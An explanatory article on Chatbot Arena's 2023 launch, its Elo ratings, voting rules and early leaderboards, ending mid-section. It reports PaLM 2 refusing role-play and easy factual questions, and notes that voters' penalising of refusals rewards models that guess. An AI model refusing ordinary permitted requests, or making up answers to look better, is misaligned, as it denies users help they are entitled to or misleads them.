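# Chatbot Arena's launch in May 2023 and its first Elo leaderboard

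## Comparing chatbots in spring 2023

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, gets replies from two chatbots whose names are hidden, and votes for the better one. LMSYS (Large Model Systems Organization), a university research group led from UC Berkeley, opened the site in late April 2023 and published its first ranking on 3 May. In the blog post *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) ranked nine chatbots using about 4,700 votes. Each chatbot got an Elo rating, as chess players do. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one competitor beats the other.

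All nine models on the first leaderboard were open-weight, meaning that outsiders could download their trained parameters (LMSYS called them "open-source"). Their makers included Meta, Stability AI and Tsinghua University. LMSYS itself made two of them, including the one in first place. The best-known chatbots of the time, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude, did not enter the ranking until a week later. These were proprietary models that people could use only through their makers' services.

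### Many new models, no common test

Most of these models were only weeks old. In February 2023, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) presented Meta's new family of language models, which had 7 to 65 billion parameters and were released to researchers. The 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size. LLaMA simply continued whatever text it received, so to turn it into a chatbot that followed instructions, developers had to fine-tune it by training it further on examples of requests with good replies.

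Fine-tuning an existing language model into a chatbot turned out to be cheap. On 13 March, a Stanford team released *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), which cost under $600. The team had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, write 52,000 examples, then trained the smallest LLaMA on them for three hours. Eleven days later, *Hello Dolly* (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), from the software company Databricks, reused the Alpaca data to train a two-year-old model from the research group EleutherAI, so Dolly is not based on LLaMA. Training took 30 minutes on one machine. On 30 March, LMSYS announced Vicuna, having spent about $300 to train LLaMA-13B on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. *Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023), from another Berkeley group, used partly the same kind of data and put the cost of a training run below $100. By mid-April,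 Databricks had replaced its model with Dolly 2.0, the version in the May ranking. Dolly 2.0 is based on EleutherAI's newer Pythia and, as Willison (2023) noted, was trained on 15,000 examples that Databricks staff helped to write.

Touvron and colleagues tested LLaMA on 20 static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a program marks against known answers. For a multiple-choice question, the program computes the probability the model assigns to each option, usually corrects for the option's length, and checks whether the most probable option is the right one. For trivia, it checks for an exact match with a reference answer.

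Chatbot replies are hard to score automatically because a request can have many good answers. Conover and colleagues showed what Dolly could do by printing samples, including a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe. The model they had started from answered the same request with something like a scrap of film script, in which a character advises against writing love letters to the dead. Any reader can see that Dolly's reply is better, but it is hard to write a program that can. The usual automatic measures don't help much. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024), a later survey of ways to judge such replies, lists F1 and ROUGE, which count overlapping words, and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of two texts. All three need a reference text, and two good love letters may have hardly a phrase in common. Wei-Lin Chiang, who co-wrote the May post and was then a doctoral student at Berkeley,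 made the same point about emails and stories in *In the Arena*, a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview.

So the model makers turned to human judges. Five of Alpaca's student authors blindly compared its replies with those of text-davinci-003. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, and Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity.

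Geng and colleagues hired about 100 raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to compare their chatbot Koala with Alpaca. The two came out about even on the 180 prompts from Alpaca's test. On 180 real user queries that the team had picked, Koala won nearly half the comparisons and won or tied 70%. The result depended on the choice of prompts, and the team pointed out that their own set resembled Koala's training data. They also excluded coding prompts because the raters could not judge the replies reliably.

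### GPT-4 as the judge

For Vicuna, LMSYS tried to do without human raters. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) gives the reasons: current chatbots handled the Alpaca questions so well that people struggled to see differences, test questions might have leaked into training data, and new benchmarks were expensive to build. The team had GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, write new questions in eight categories, among them roleplay, coding and maths, and Fermi problems (rough estimates of unknown quantities). They selected ten per category, 80 in all, and collected answers from five chatbots. Then they put Vicuna's answer and one rival's answer into a single prompt and asked GPT-4 to score both out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The totals, out of a possible 800, were these:

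| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Google's Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

Vicuna's score of 638 was 92% of ChatGPT's 693, and the post's title advertised "90%* ChatGPT Quality". A note on the asterisk called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The 92% is a ratio of scores and a poor guide to how often Vicuna gave the better answer. GPT-4 rated Vicuna equal to or better than ChatGPT on 45% of the questions and rated ChatGPT better on the rest.

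LMSYS immediately listed some of the method's weaknesses: GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and maths, and language models make things up. In the table, Vicuna's total also varied by 66 points depending on which rival's answers GPT-4 compared with Vicuna's, more than the 55 points between Vicuna and ChatGPT. A mark out of ten therefore meant little outside the pair in which GPT-4 gave it. GPT-4 had also written the questions as well as marking the answers, and Vicuna had been trained on the output of another OpenAI model. LMSYS had not yet checked GPT-4's verdicts against those of human readers.

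Each team chose its own test and could report a good result on it, but nobody could combine the results of different teams. Koala at least tied with ChatGPT in over half of its comparisons, and Vicuna did so in 45%. These figures weren't comparable because paid raters judged Koala and GPT-4 judged Vicuna, on different questions. The Arena's voters later ranked Vicuna above Koala.

This mattered to the students who had built Vicuna. Chiang told Latent Space that their biggest challenge had been how to evaluate the model and argue that it was better than others. He was blunter with Quinn in *In The Arena*, a profile published by the venture firm Felicis, which has invested in the company that grew out of the site. Stanford had its own open chatbot, and the Vicuna team wanted to show "basically that Berkeley is better than Stanford". They were not going to persuade Stanford with a non-scientific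 score from an untested judge in a contest they had organised and won themselves.

### What LMSYS wanted from a ranking

Zheng and colleagues assumed that people have to compare replies in pairs when no program can score them. They then named three properties that a good system for such comparisons should have.

The first is scalability, meaning the system should handle many models even when nobody can collect enough votes on every pair. Nine models make 36 pairs, so 4,700 votes average about 130 per pair. With thirty models there would be 435 pairs, and the same votes would average about eleven per pair. The system would then have to compare two models partly by their results against common opponents.

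Incrementality means that evaluating a new model should take only a small number of trials. This came up in the first week, when LMSYS added its own FastChat-T5 towards the end of the voting. New models were arriving every week, and a system that had to start over for each one could not have kept up.

The last property is a unique order. For any two models, the system should show which ranks higher or whether they tie. The Vicuna test could not do this because every comparison included Vicuna. It gave Alpaca 583 points and LLaMA 513, but GPT-4 never compared their answers directly. Pairwise votes can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Giving each model a single rating prevents such cycles in the ranking.

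According to Zheng and colleagues, existing systems rarely had all three properties. They set the alternatives side by side as follows:

| Method | Source of questions | Judge | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, lm-evaluation-harness | Academic datasets | Program | Basic metrics |
| OpenAI's evals | Mixed | Program or model | Basic metrics |
| Alpaca evaluation | Self-instruct evaluation set | Human | Share of comparisons won |
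| Vicuna evaluation | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Share of comparisons won |
| Chatbot Arena | Users | Users | Elo ratings |

HELM, from Stanford, was the most thorough of the static benchmarks. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) compared 30 models under the same conditions on 16 core scenarios, measuring accuracy, toxicity, bias and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy). A vote for the better reply combines all such qualities into one choice, so nobody can tell afterwards which of them decided it. In 2023, however, HELM lacked a way to handle open-ended requests. Taori and colleagues planned to test Alpaca on it and hoped that it would come to include more such requests.

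The lm-evaluation-harness is a widely used tool for running academic benchmarks. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), written by its developers, reports that results are sensitive to the details of the set-up and that fair comparisons between methods are difficult, so having an answer key does not guarantee a fair comparison. OpenAI's *Evals* was a framework with a public registry of tests that outsiders could add to. It was first used to evaluate OpenAI's own models, and Zheng and colleagues objected that it offered no way to rank all the participating models.

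### Anthropic's Elo scores

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had already used Elo ratings for chatbots, as the May post acknowledges in one sentence. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the company paid workers on Mechanical Turk and the freelancing site Upwork to chat with two models at once. At each turn, the worker saw one reply from each model and picked the better one, and the conversation continued. Every pick counted as a win for the chosen model, and the researchers discarded comparisons when the worker was unsure.

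They then turned the wins into ratings by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ratings that make the observed results most probable. For models A and B with $N_A$ and $N_B$ wins, the quantity to maximise is

$$N_A \log p + N_B \log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a worker prefers A's reply, as predicted from the gap between the two Elo scores. With only two models the answer is simple. If A wins 64 of 100 comparisons, the best fit puts A 100 points ahead, the same conversion that Anthropic gave in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), where it had used Elo scores before. With more models, one adds up the expression over all pairs, and each model's single score has to fit all of its opponents as well as possible. Only the win counts enter the calculation, so the order of the comparisons makes no difference. LMSYS computed its first ratings differently,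 with an update after every vote.

Bai and colleagues acknowledged limits in such data. Their workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on the better reply only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Workers often preferred replies that contained dead web links. The paper also warns that preferences may not be transitive (people may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A), while scores force them into a single order. The ratings give LMSYS the unique order it wanted, but they will hide any such cycle in voters' preferences.

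LMSYS changed who voted and what they voted on. Anthropic had vetted its workers by spot-checking their writing, and had told them to reward replies that were helpful and honest. The Arena let anyone vote, unpaid, and judge replies by their own standards. Visitors got free use of the models, which Chiang's colleague Anastasios Angelopoulos told Latent Space was why people came. Both groups wrote their own messages, but Anthropic's workers did so as a paid task, while Arena visitors could ask whatever they wanted to know. LMSYS also ranked models from eight makers together, whereas Anthropic had mostly compared versions of its own models to see whether its training worked.

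According to Chiang in 2024, the Arena developed without an advance plan. LMSYS had put up a demo site for Vicuna, and the students added some new models to it as they appeared. They noticed that people wanted to compare models, so they built a page that showed two side by side, with the names visible. They then decided to hide the names and let visitors vote, so that "the community decides which one is better, not us". In Quinn's slightly different account, Chiang enlisted fellow students to compare a language model's verdicts with human preferences, and that work became the first version of the Arena. The two accounts are compatible, since LMSYS also needed votes from people who did not know the models' names to find out whether GPT-4 had been a fair judge.

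## How the first battles were run and rated

### From prompt to vote

LMSYS gave Arena visitors no set questions so that the votes would cover whatever people wanted to ask, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Both models received the visitor's message, and their replies appeared side by side. Visitors who could not decide could write to both models again and compare the next replies. *Chatbot Arena*, a 2024 paper by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, reports an average of 1.3 turns per conversation, so most people voted after a single exchange.

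LMSYS asked visitors to choose between the two replies rather than score each one, because a crowd of strangers would not score to the same standard. Visitors who saw no winner could click "tie" or "both are bad". The site showed the models' names only after the vote, and the visitor could then keep talking to the same two models or start a new battle. LMSYS logged everything but counted only the votes that people cast before they saw the names. This excluded votes from the older side-by-side page, where visitors picked two models by name.

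### What hiding the names does

Arena, as the site is now called, still hides the models' names to remove bias. People who have heard that a model is good may read its replies more kindly, and its fans may vote for it without reading them. LMSYS had particular reason to worry about this, since some of its first visitors probably knew the group through Vicuna.

It is hard to tell how much seeing the models' names affected the ratings. Qiita's *LLMのイロレーティング2* ("Elo ratings of language models 2"), a Japanese programmer's analysis of LMSYS's vote file up to July 2023, rates Vicuna-13B at 1021 from anonymous votes and 1069 from votes with the names showing. Most of that difference probably had nothing to do with names, because Vicuna's anonymous rating came out between 1055 and 1060 when the programmer shuffled the same votes.

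Hiding the models' names does not help if a visitor can find out which one is replying, most easily by asking it. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, hosts a copy of a sample training file that answers the question "Who are you?" with "I am Vicuna". A model trained on such examples will reveal its name. LMSYS threw out votes if the visitor had asked for a model's name, according to The Decoder's *Chatbot Arena helps you find the best open-source chatbot*, a news article from May 2023. By 2024, LMSYS was searching conversations for the names of models and companies, such as Claude or OpenAI, and removing any that contained them. The launch post calls its votes "valid" without listing the rules, so the first filter may have been cruder.

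A keyword filter also misses anyone who recognises a model by how it responds. The programmer on Qiita thought that a regular user could probably spot ChatGPT by its indented paragraphs and bold type, or guess a model from how fast its text appeared. In April 2023, people who had already used LMSYS's demo were best placed to recognise Vicuna this way.

### The votes of 24 April to 1 May

Zheng and colleagues did not say how many people cast the roughly 4,700 votes behind the first leaderboard. Most of the prompts were in English, which probably hurt ChatGLM, a bilingual model from Tsinghua University. When LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) split a larger set of votes by language, ChatGLM did better in other languages than in English, and Koala did worse.

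The number of votes per pair varied considerably around the average of about 130. At first, LMSYS used an expected ranking from its own benchmarks to favour pairings it thought would be strong. It later switched to uniform sampling, in which every pair is equally likely, to cover the whole ranking better. The eight pairs involving FastChat-T5 also had less time to collect votes because that model was added late.

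Even in July, Vicuna and Koala had met 1,155 times, about twice as often as most other pairs. Uneven pairing can make ratings take longer to settle, though it does not directly favour either model, because an Elo update accounts for the opponent's rating. The Qiita programmer simulated 20,000 battles among 22 models, using the update rule described below. The ratings had just about settled by the end with random pairings, but not when the simulation mostly avoided pairs more than 150 points apart. Each model had about 1,800 battles in the simulation, compared with about 1,040 in the launch data.

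LMSYS published the votes and a notebook that calculated the ratings, but it held back the conversations because of concerns about privacy and toxic content. Outsiders could therefore recalculate the ratings but couldn't check whether voters had preferred correct replies, or whether a model's name had got past the filter. In July, LMSYS (2023) released a set of Arena conversations with their votes.

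### Turning votes into ratings

The Elo calculation has two steps. Before a battle, the ratings of models A and B give an expected score for A:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

If the ratings are equal, the expected score is 0.5. If A is 400 points ahead, it is 10/11, or odds of ten to one. After the vote, A's rating changes in proportion to how far the result differed from the expectation:

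$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 if A won, 0 if it lost and 0.5 for a tie. The constant $K$, or K-factor, sets how far a single result can move a rating. With a large $K$, new models approach their proper ratings quickly, but ratings fluctuate more. In a December 2023 blog post, LMSYS wrote that ratings had varied considerably at launch, and that it had tried to tune $K$ to keep them stable while still letting new models rise quickly.

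The launch post gives the formula without a value for $K$. The example here uses $K=4$, the default in later LMSYS code (copied on Hugging Face). This is low compared with 32, which bryanyzhu's blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* gives as a common value in chess.

Take Vicuna, with 1169 points on 3 May, against Koala, with 1082. The gap is 87 points, so Vicuna's expected score is

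$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-87/400}} \approx 0.62$$

and Koala's is 0.38. Suppose Koala wins. Vicuna's rating changes by $4 \times (0-0.62)$, a loss of about 2.5 points, which takes it to 1166.5. Koala gains the same amount and rises to 1084.5. Had Vicuna won, it would have gained only 1.5 points, because the ratings already favoured it. A tie would have cost it half a point. At this rate Koala would need about 20 wins in a row to catch up. With the chess value of 32, a single Koala win would move each model by 20 points.

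The later code treats "both are bad" as a tie. The Qiita programmer objected to this because a voter who rejects both replies has not really said the models are equally good. Voters chose "both are bad" in 183 of the 1,155 battles between Vicuna and Koala, and chose a tie in another 237.

### The table of 3 May

LMSYS published these ratings on 3 May 2023. The last column, which is not in the original, applies the formula above to a battle against an imaginary model rated 1000.

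| Rank | Model | Maker | Elo rating | Expected score against a model rated 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vicuna-13B | LMSYS | 1169 | 0.73 |
| 2 | Koala-13B | Berkeley AI Research | 1082 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Oasst-Pythia-12B | LAION | 1065 | 0.59 |
| 4 | Alpaca-13B | Stanford | 1008 | 0.51 |
| 5 | ChatGLM-6B | Tsinghua University | 985 | 0.48 |
| 6 | FastChat-T5-3B | LMSYS | 951 | 0.43 |
| 7 | Dolly-V2-12B | Databricks | 944 | 0.42 |
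| 8 | LLaMA-13B | Meta | 932 | 0.40 |
| 9 | StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B | Stability AI | 858 | 0.31 |

The order is mostly plausible. LLaMA, which was not trained as a chatbot, came eighth, while three chatbots built on it came first, second and fourth. Vicuna, Alpaca and LLaMA also finished in the same order as in GPT-4's scoring in March.

The nine ratings add up to 8,994, an average of 999. In the later code, every model starts at 1000 and whatever one model gains in a battle the other loses, so the average stays at 1000 however good or bad the models are. (Dropping the decimals from nine ratings would account for the missing six points.) A rating therefore shows how a model compares with the models it has played, and it can change when its opponents change. In the table of 10 May, after stronger models had joined, Vicuna stood at 1083, although nobody had reported any change to the model.

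### Did the ratings predict the votes?

Zheng and colleagues checked the ratings by printing one grid of how often each model had beaten each of the others and another of the win rates that the ratings predicted. They concluded that the predictions were relatively good, but gave no figure for the size of the errors. The test was also fairly easy, because they had calculated the ratings from the same votes.

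There is a further problem with the comparison. The observed grid showed win fractions, which leave out ties. If the launch notebook counted a tie as half a win, as the later code does, then the ratings predicted something else, namely a score in which ties count for half. The two can differ a lot when there are many ties. Qiita prints the results up to July 2023 for four pairs that had met more than 600 times, all of them from the first leaderboard, so it is possible to compare both measures with what the 3 May ratings predicted:

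| Pair (stronger model first) | Predicted score, 3 May ratings | Score to July, ties as half | Win fraction to July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna–Koala | 62% | 61% | 68% |
| Vicuna–Oasst-Pythia | 65% | 70% | 78% |
| Vicuna–Alpaca | 72% | 71% | 79% |
| Koala–Oasst-Pythia | 52% | 61% | 67% |

The July results include the votes from the first week, so this is not a clean test either. Counting each tie as half a win, two of the predictions are within about a percentage point. The other two are off in the same direction because Oasst-Pythia's rating in the first table was too high. All four win fractions are further from 50% than the predictions, so using the 3 May ratings to forecast how often Vicuna would win a decided battle would have given too low a figure.

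### How firm the ranking was

LMSYS published no margins of error, so the figures here are rough estimates. For two evenly matched models with 130 votes between them, the 95% margin on the score is nearly nine percentage points either way, or about 60 Elo points. A model's rating is more precise because it draws on all of the model's battles. With about 1,040 battles, the margin is about 20 Elo points either way for a rating and about 30 for the gap between two models. These rating margins are, if anything, too narrow, because Elo gives extra weight to the latest results.

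By that standard, Vicuna's 87-point lead was real, at least among these voters. The 17-point gap between Koala and Oasst-Pythia was too small to settle which was better, as were the gaps between the models in sixth, seventh and eighth place, which spanned 19 points in total. LMSYS had wanted a unique order, and the table gives each model its own rank, but several of those ranks could easily have been different.

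StableLM seemed to be clearly last, 74 points behind LLaMA. By 10 May, with about 13,000 votes in all, StableLM was 80 points ahead of LLaMA, at 906 to 826, and fifth among the original nine. That swing is much larger than the margins above would suggest. The order of the votes may partly explain it, since shuffling the same votes in the July data moved StableLM by 50 to 60 points. Vicuna, Koala and Oasst-Pythia were still the top three of the original nine, in that order.

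The voters were people who had heard of a research group's website and chose to spend time there, mostly writing in English, so collecting more votes would not have made them more typical. LMSYS did not test whether voters knew enough to judge the answers, and they may have asked for different things than office workers or schoolchildren would have. LMSYS also described no check in its launch post for people who voted many times to help a favourite. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues presented a statistical test for abnormal voting from an internet address, which they still called a first step.

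### The organiser's own model came first

LMSYS made the winning model, chose the entrants, set the pairings, decided which votes were valid and ran the models on its own software, FastChat. This could matter because the same model can behave differently depending on how it is set up. A week later, LMSYS noticed that GPT-4 gave slightly different answers through OpenAI's programming interface than in ChatGPT, and suspected that the prompts or sampling settings were the cause. Koala or StableLM could have lost votes because of poorly chosen settings, even if no one intended it. There is no evidence that this happened, but outsiders could not rule it out from the votes alone.

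Anonymous voting is the best answer to the suspicion that LMSYS favoured Vicuna. In March, LMSYS had been able to choose the judge and the questions, but in the Arena it could not award Vicuna the win, and a visitor who wanted Vicuna to win had to recognise it first. Publishing the votes also helped, because a rival could recalculate the ranking and check whether it depended on an odd choice of method. But readers could not tell from the file which votes LMSYS had thrown out, or whether it had been right to do so.

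LMSYS published a middling result for its own model, FastChat-T5, but the sixth place is weaker evidence of impartiality than it looks. With 3 billion parameters, FastChat-T5 was the smallest model in the contest, yet it finished just ahead of Dolly and LLaMA, which were about four times its size. It also joined late, so if its rating started from 1000, like those in the later code, it had fewer battles in which to move away from the average, and its score of 951 may overstate its strength.

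By July, Vicuna had beaten Koala 497 times and lost to it 238 times, so luck is very unlikely to explain its first-week results. But those battles also took place on LMSYS's site, so the way LMSYS ran the models may still have given Vicuna an advantage.

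## ChatGPT and Claude join, and readers respond, in May 2023

The first leaderboard, which Vicuna topped, did not include the chatbots that most people had heard of. On 10 May, LMSYS added four models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo (the model behind the free version of ChatGPT), Anthropic's Claude-v1, and RWKV-4-Raven-14B, an open-weight model that volunteers had helped to add. The new ratings used about 13,000 anonymous votes from 24 April to 8 May, including the 4,700 behind the first table. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) followed on 25 May, with 17 models and about 27,000 votes.

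These are the ratings on all three dates. The numbers in brackets are places among the original nine models.

| Model | 3 May | 10 May | 25 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 1274 | 1225 |
| Claude-v1 | – | 1224 | 1195 |
| Claude-instant-v1 | – | – | 1153 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | – | 1155 | 1143 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1169 (1) | 1083 (1) | 1054 (1) |
| PaLM 2 | – | – | 1042 |
| Vicuna-7B | – | – | 1007 |
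| Koala-13B | 1082 (2) | 1022 (2) | 980 (2) |
| MPT-7B-chat | – | – | 952 |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 951 (6) | 902 (7) | 941 (3) |
| Alpaca-13B | 1008 (4) | 904 (6) | 937 (4) |
| RWKV-4-Raven-14B | – | 989 | 928 |
| Oasst-Pythia-12B | 1065 (3) | 928 (3) | 921 (5=) |
| ChatGLM-6B | 985 (5) | 918 (4) | 921 (5=) |
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B | 858 (9) | 906 (5) | 882 (7) |
| Dolly-V2-12B | 944 (7) | 863 (8) | 866 (8) |
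| LLaMA-13B | 932 (8) | 826 (9) | 854 (9) |

### The new top three

The three proprietary models took the first three places on 10 May. GPT-4 led Vicuna by 191 points. Excluding ties, it won 82% of its battles against Vicuna and 79% against GPT-3.5-turbo. LMSYS called the gap between proprietary and open models substantial, but noted that the open ones were generally smaller, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

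Claude won 32 of its 66 untied battles with GPT-4, or 48%, and LMSYS congratulated Anthropic on the result. With so few battles, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so Claude's true share could have been anywhere from 36% to 61%. That range corresponds to an Elo rating between nearly 100 points below GPT-4's and more than 70 points above it. GPT-4's 50-point lead in the table must have come mainly from its battles with other models.

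LMSYS also published a battle that GPT-4 lost to Claude. The question required careful planning, and the two answers were similar, but the voter preferred Claude's. LMSYS thought Claude's answer was marginally better because it put a needle on top. When LMSYS tried the question again, GPT-4 sometimes gave the same order as Claude. A model's output is partly random, so a vote can depend on which of several possible answers the visitor got.

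### Why Vicuna fell

Vicuna dropped from 1169 to 1083 in a week because, as the 10 May post explains, the open models were now losing many battles to the proprietary ones. Every Elo point one model gains is lost by another. If the four newcomers started at 1000, as in LMSYS's later code, they had gained 642 points between them by 10 May, exactly as many as the original nine had lost. The average of all 13 ratings was still just under 1000.

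A defeat by a newcomer lowers the leader's rating most at the start, when the newcomer's rating is still too low. With a K-factor of 4, Vicuna at 1169 would lose 2.9 points if it lost to GPT-4 at 1000. At the ratings of 10 May, it would lose only one point for the same defeat.

LMSYS compared these changes to the rises and falls in chess players' ratings. But a chess player's rating may fall because the player has got worse, while Vicuna's fell only because it was compared with stronger models. The gap between two models' ratings is a better guide than either rating alone. Vicuna led Koala by 87 points on 3 May, 61 on 10 May and 74 on 25 May, so its lead over its closest rival changed much less than its rating.

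StableLM's score rose by 48 points, while the other eight original models lost 86 on average. LMSYS wrote that the scores of all the open models had gone down, and did not comment on StableLM's rise.

### What stayed the same

Vicuna and Koala were first and second among the original nine models on all three dates, and Dolly and LLaMA were in the bottom three each time. The order of the other five kept changing. FastChat-T5 went from sixth to seventh to third, and StableLM went from ninth to fifth to seventh. On 25 May, third place was only 20 points ahead of the two models tied for fifth.

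By then each model had fought more than 3,000 battles on average, which should have settled more of the order, but an Elo rating depends mostly on a model's last few hundred battles. With a K-factor of 4, a result loses half its influence on a model's rating after roughly 120 more battles against well-matched opponents. Chance alone can therefore move a rating by 30 to 40 points either way, however many votes LMSYS collects. That is enough to explain most of the reshuffling in the middle of the leaderboard, but StableLM's jump in the first week looks too large to be chance alone.

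LMSYS had wanted a system that could place a new model after a small number of battles, but RWKV's results show how risky it was to judge one quickly. RWKV is a recurrent neural network, an older design than the transformers it competed against, and LMSYS was surprised by how well it did. On 10 May it was the third-best open model, and it had won more than half of its untied battles against every other open model except Vicuna. By 25 May it had lost 61 points and was behind FastChat-T5, a model less than a quarter of its size. The average rating of the original nine models was 928 on both dates, so RWKV's fall was not part of a general decline.

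### PaLM 2 and refusals

The 25 May table included Google's new PaLM 2, which LMSYS reached through Google's cloud service. After about 1,800 battles, it ranked sixth with 1042 points, 12 behind Vicuna-13B, which had cost LMSYS about $300 to train. LMSYS called the two nearly tied. PaLM 2 had won 53% of its battles with Vicuna and did comparatively well against the top four, but it lost too often to weak models. Losses to models outside the top four made up 21.6% of all its battles, compared with 12.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

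One reason was that PaLM 2 often refused to answer. It turned down many role-play requests, such as acting as a Linux terminal, and sometimes refused easy, uncontroversial factual questions. LMSYS roughly estimated that refusals caused 20.9% of its losses, and 30.8% of its losses to models outside the top four. (The post's wording is ambiguous, but 30.8% is hard to square with the other figures unless it is a share of losses.) On that reading, refusals against weaker models accounted for defeats in nearly 7% of all PaLM 2's battles. Without those defeats, the share of battles it lost to weaker models would fall from 21.6% to about 15%, not far from GPT-3.5-turbo's figure. Refusals could explain at most this much, because PaLM 2 might have lost some of those battles anyway.

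PaLM 2 came 16th out of 17 when LMSYS counted only conversations in languages other than English, and it failed some simple reasoning questions. LMSYS could not reproduce several of the multilingual examples in Google's report on the model.

Still, LMSYS conceded that the refusals had exposed a flaw in its method, since casual users were "more likely to penalize abstention over subtly inaccurate responses". A vote does not show whether a refusal deserved to be penalised. Someone who asks a model to act as a Linux terminal and gets an apology has good reason to prefer a model that tries. But when a model declines because it does not know the answer, a rival that makes something up will win unless the voter spots the mistake, which gives a company that wants a high rating a reason to train its model to guess.

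The problem continued after PaLM 2. Lambert (2024) wrote in *ChatBotArena* that it was generally accepted that the site's users were biased against refusals. By then LMSYS had added an option to view the ranking with refusals excluded.

### How people used the ranking

Readers quickly began using the ranking, often without its caveats. The Decoder covered the 10 May table in an article for people looking for a good open chatbot, and recommended the page where visitors could compare two named models. It reported that Claude was on par with GPT-4 but didn't mention that this was based on 66 battles.

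On 23 May, Karpathy (2023), then a researcher at OpenAI, showed the ranking in "State of GPT", a talk at Microsoft's Build conference. He told developers that GPT-4 was the best assistant "by far", followed by Claude and GPT-3.5, the same order as in the 10 May table. He added that, as far as he knew, only these three models had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers collect people's choices between replies, train a second model to predict those choices, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well. He believed that developers had trained the other models only on examples of good replies.

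The table fits Karpathy's point but is weak evidence for it. The top three models probably also differed from the rest in size and training data. RLHF also trains a model on choices much like those Arena visitors make, so it should help more in the Arena than on, say, an arithmetic test.

The ranking reached business readers on 5 June, when Shao and Newcomer (2023) put the 25 May table first in *14 Charts That Tell the Story of AI Right Now*, a collection otherwise largely about start-ups, funding and app downloads. They found Vicuna's fifth place the most surprising result and took it as a sign that private companies might not dominate the field. On 10 May, LMSYS had called much the same gap between Vicuna and the private companies' models substantial. Both descriptions are defensible, because on the 25 May ratings Vicuna would score about 27% against GPT-4, which is a heavy defeat but a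 good result for a model that cost so little. Shao and Newcomer also wrote that Vicuna was built on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, when it was in fact built on LLaMA.

*Chatbot Cage Match* (2023), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported the standings of 19 July. GPT-4 was still first, ahead of two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Vicuna.

LMSYS wrote that by 10 May many developers were also eager to see how their chatbots would do. It planned to let them connect models running on their own machines. Two weeks later, it had received so many requests that it warned it might not have the computing power to meet them all.

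However, the number of users fell after the initial launch, and at some point the project "did not look promising", Angelopoulos told Latent Space. He had joined a couple of months after the launch to work on the statistics. According to Lambert, Hao Zhang, one of the founders, said the Arena almost died a few months in for lack of support.

LMSYS's own vote totals fit these recollections. Between 8 and 22 May, the Arena collected about 14,000 votes, or 1,000 a day. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) gives a total of 42,000 votes by 19 June, which means only about 540 a day over the four weeks after 22 May. Votes don't measure visitors directly, but the voting rate had nearly halved while the press was still writing about the ranking.

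### Easy prompts and lay voters

The main early objection was that the Arena could not show which models were good at difficult things, because visitors rarely ask hard questions and, when they do, most of them cannot tell which answer is better. LMSYS credited this objection to two online discussions, which the 25 May post links only as "thread 1" and "thread 2". LMSYS accepted both points and added that some specialist questions would be too hard for 99% of non-experts.

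When few prompts are hard, the ratings understate the gap between good and mediocre models. Suppose the better of two models wins 90% of battles on hard prompts but only half on easy ones, and that one prompt in ten is hard. It will win 54% overall, a lead of 28 Elo points. On hard prompts alone, it would lead by about 380. The order is still correct, but random error in these early tables could easily hide a 28-point lead. LMSYS had noticed something like this by 10 May, when it wrote that Vicuna could match GPT-4 on many easy questions and that people might use a cheaper model for those.

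Voters who cannot judge the answers are a more serious problem, because they can put the models in the wrong order. If they prefer a wrong answer because it reads better than a right one, collecting more votes will only make the wrong order look more certain.

LMSYS replied that it had designed the Arena to measure how well chatbots do in ordinary use, and that the results might not match research benchmarks of complex reasoning. It promised a separate tournament in which experts would write the questions and judge the answers. In June, LMSYS added MT-Bench, a set of harder questions, to the leaderboard, but used GPT-4 rather than experts to judge the answers.

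### What crowdworkers missed

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which had already come out in May, gave evidence on how well lay people judge such answers. It studied models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Koala's seven makers were among the paper's eight authors, so they were criticising a method they had used themselves.

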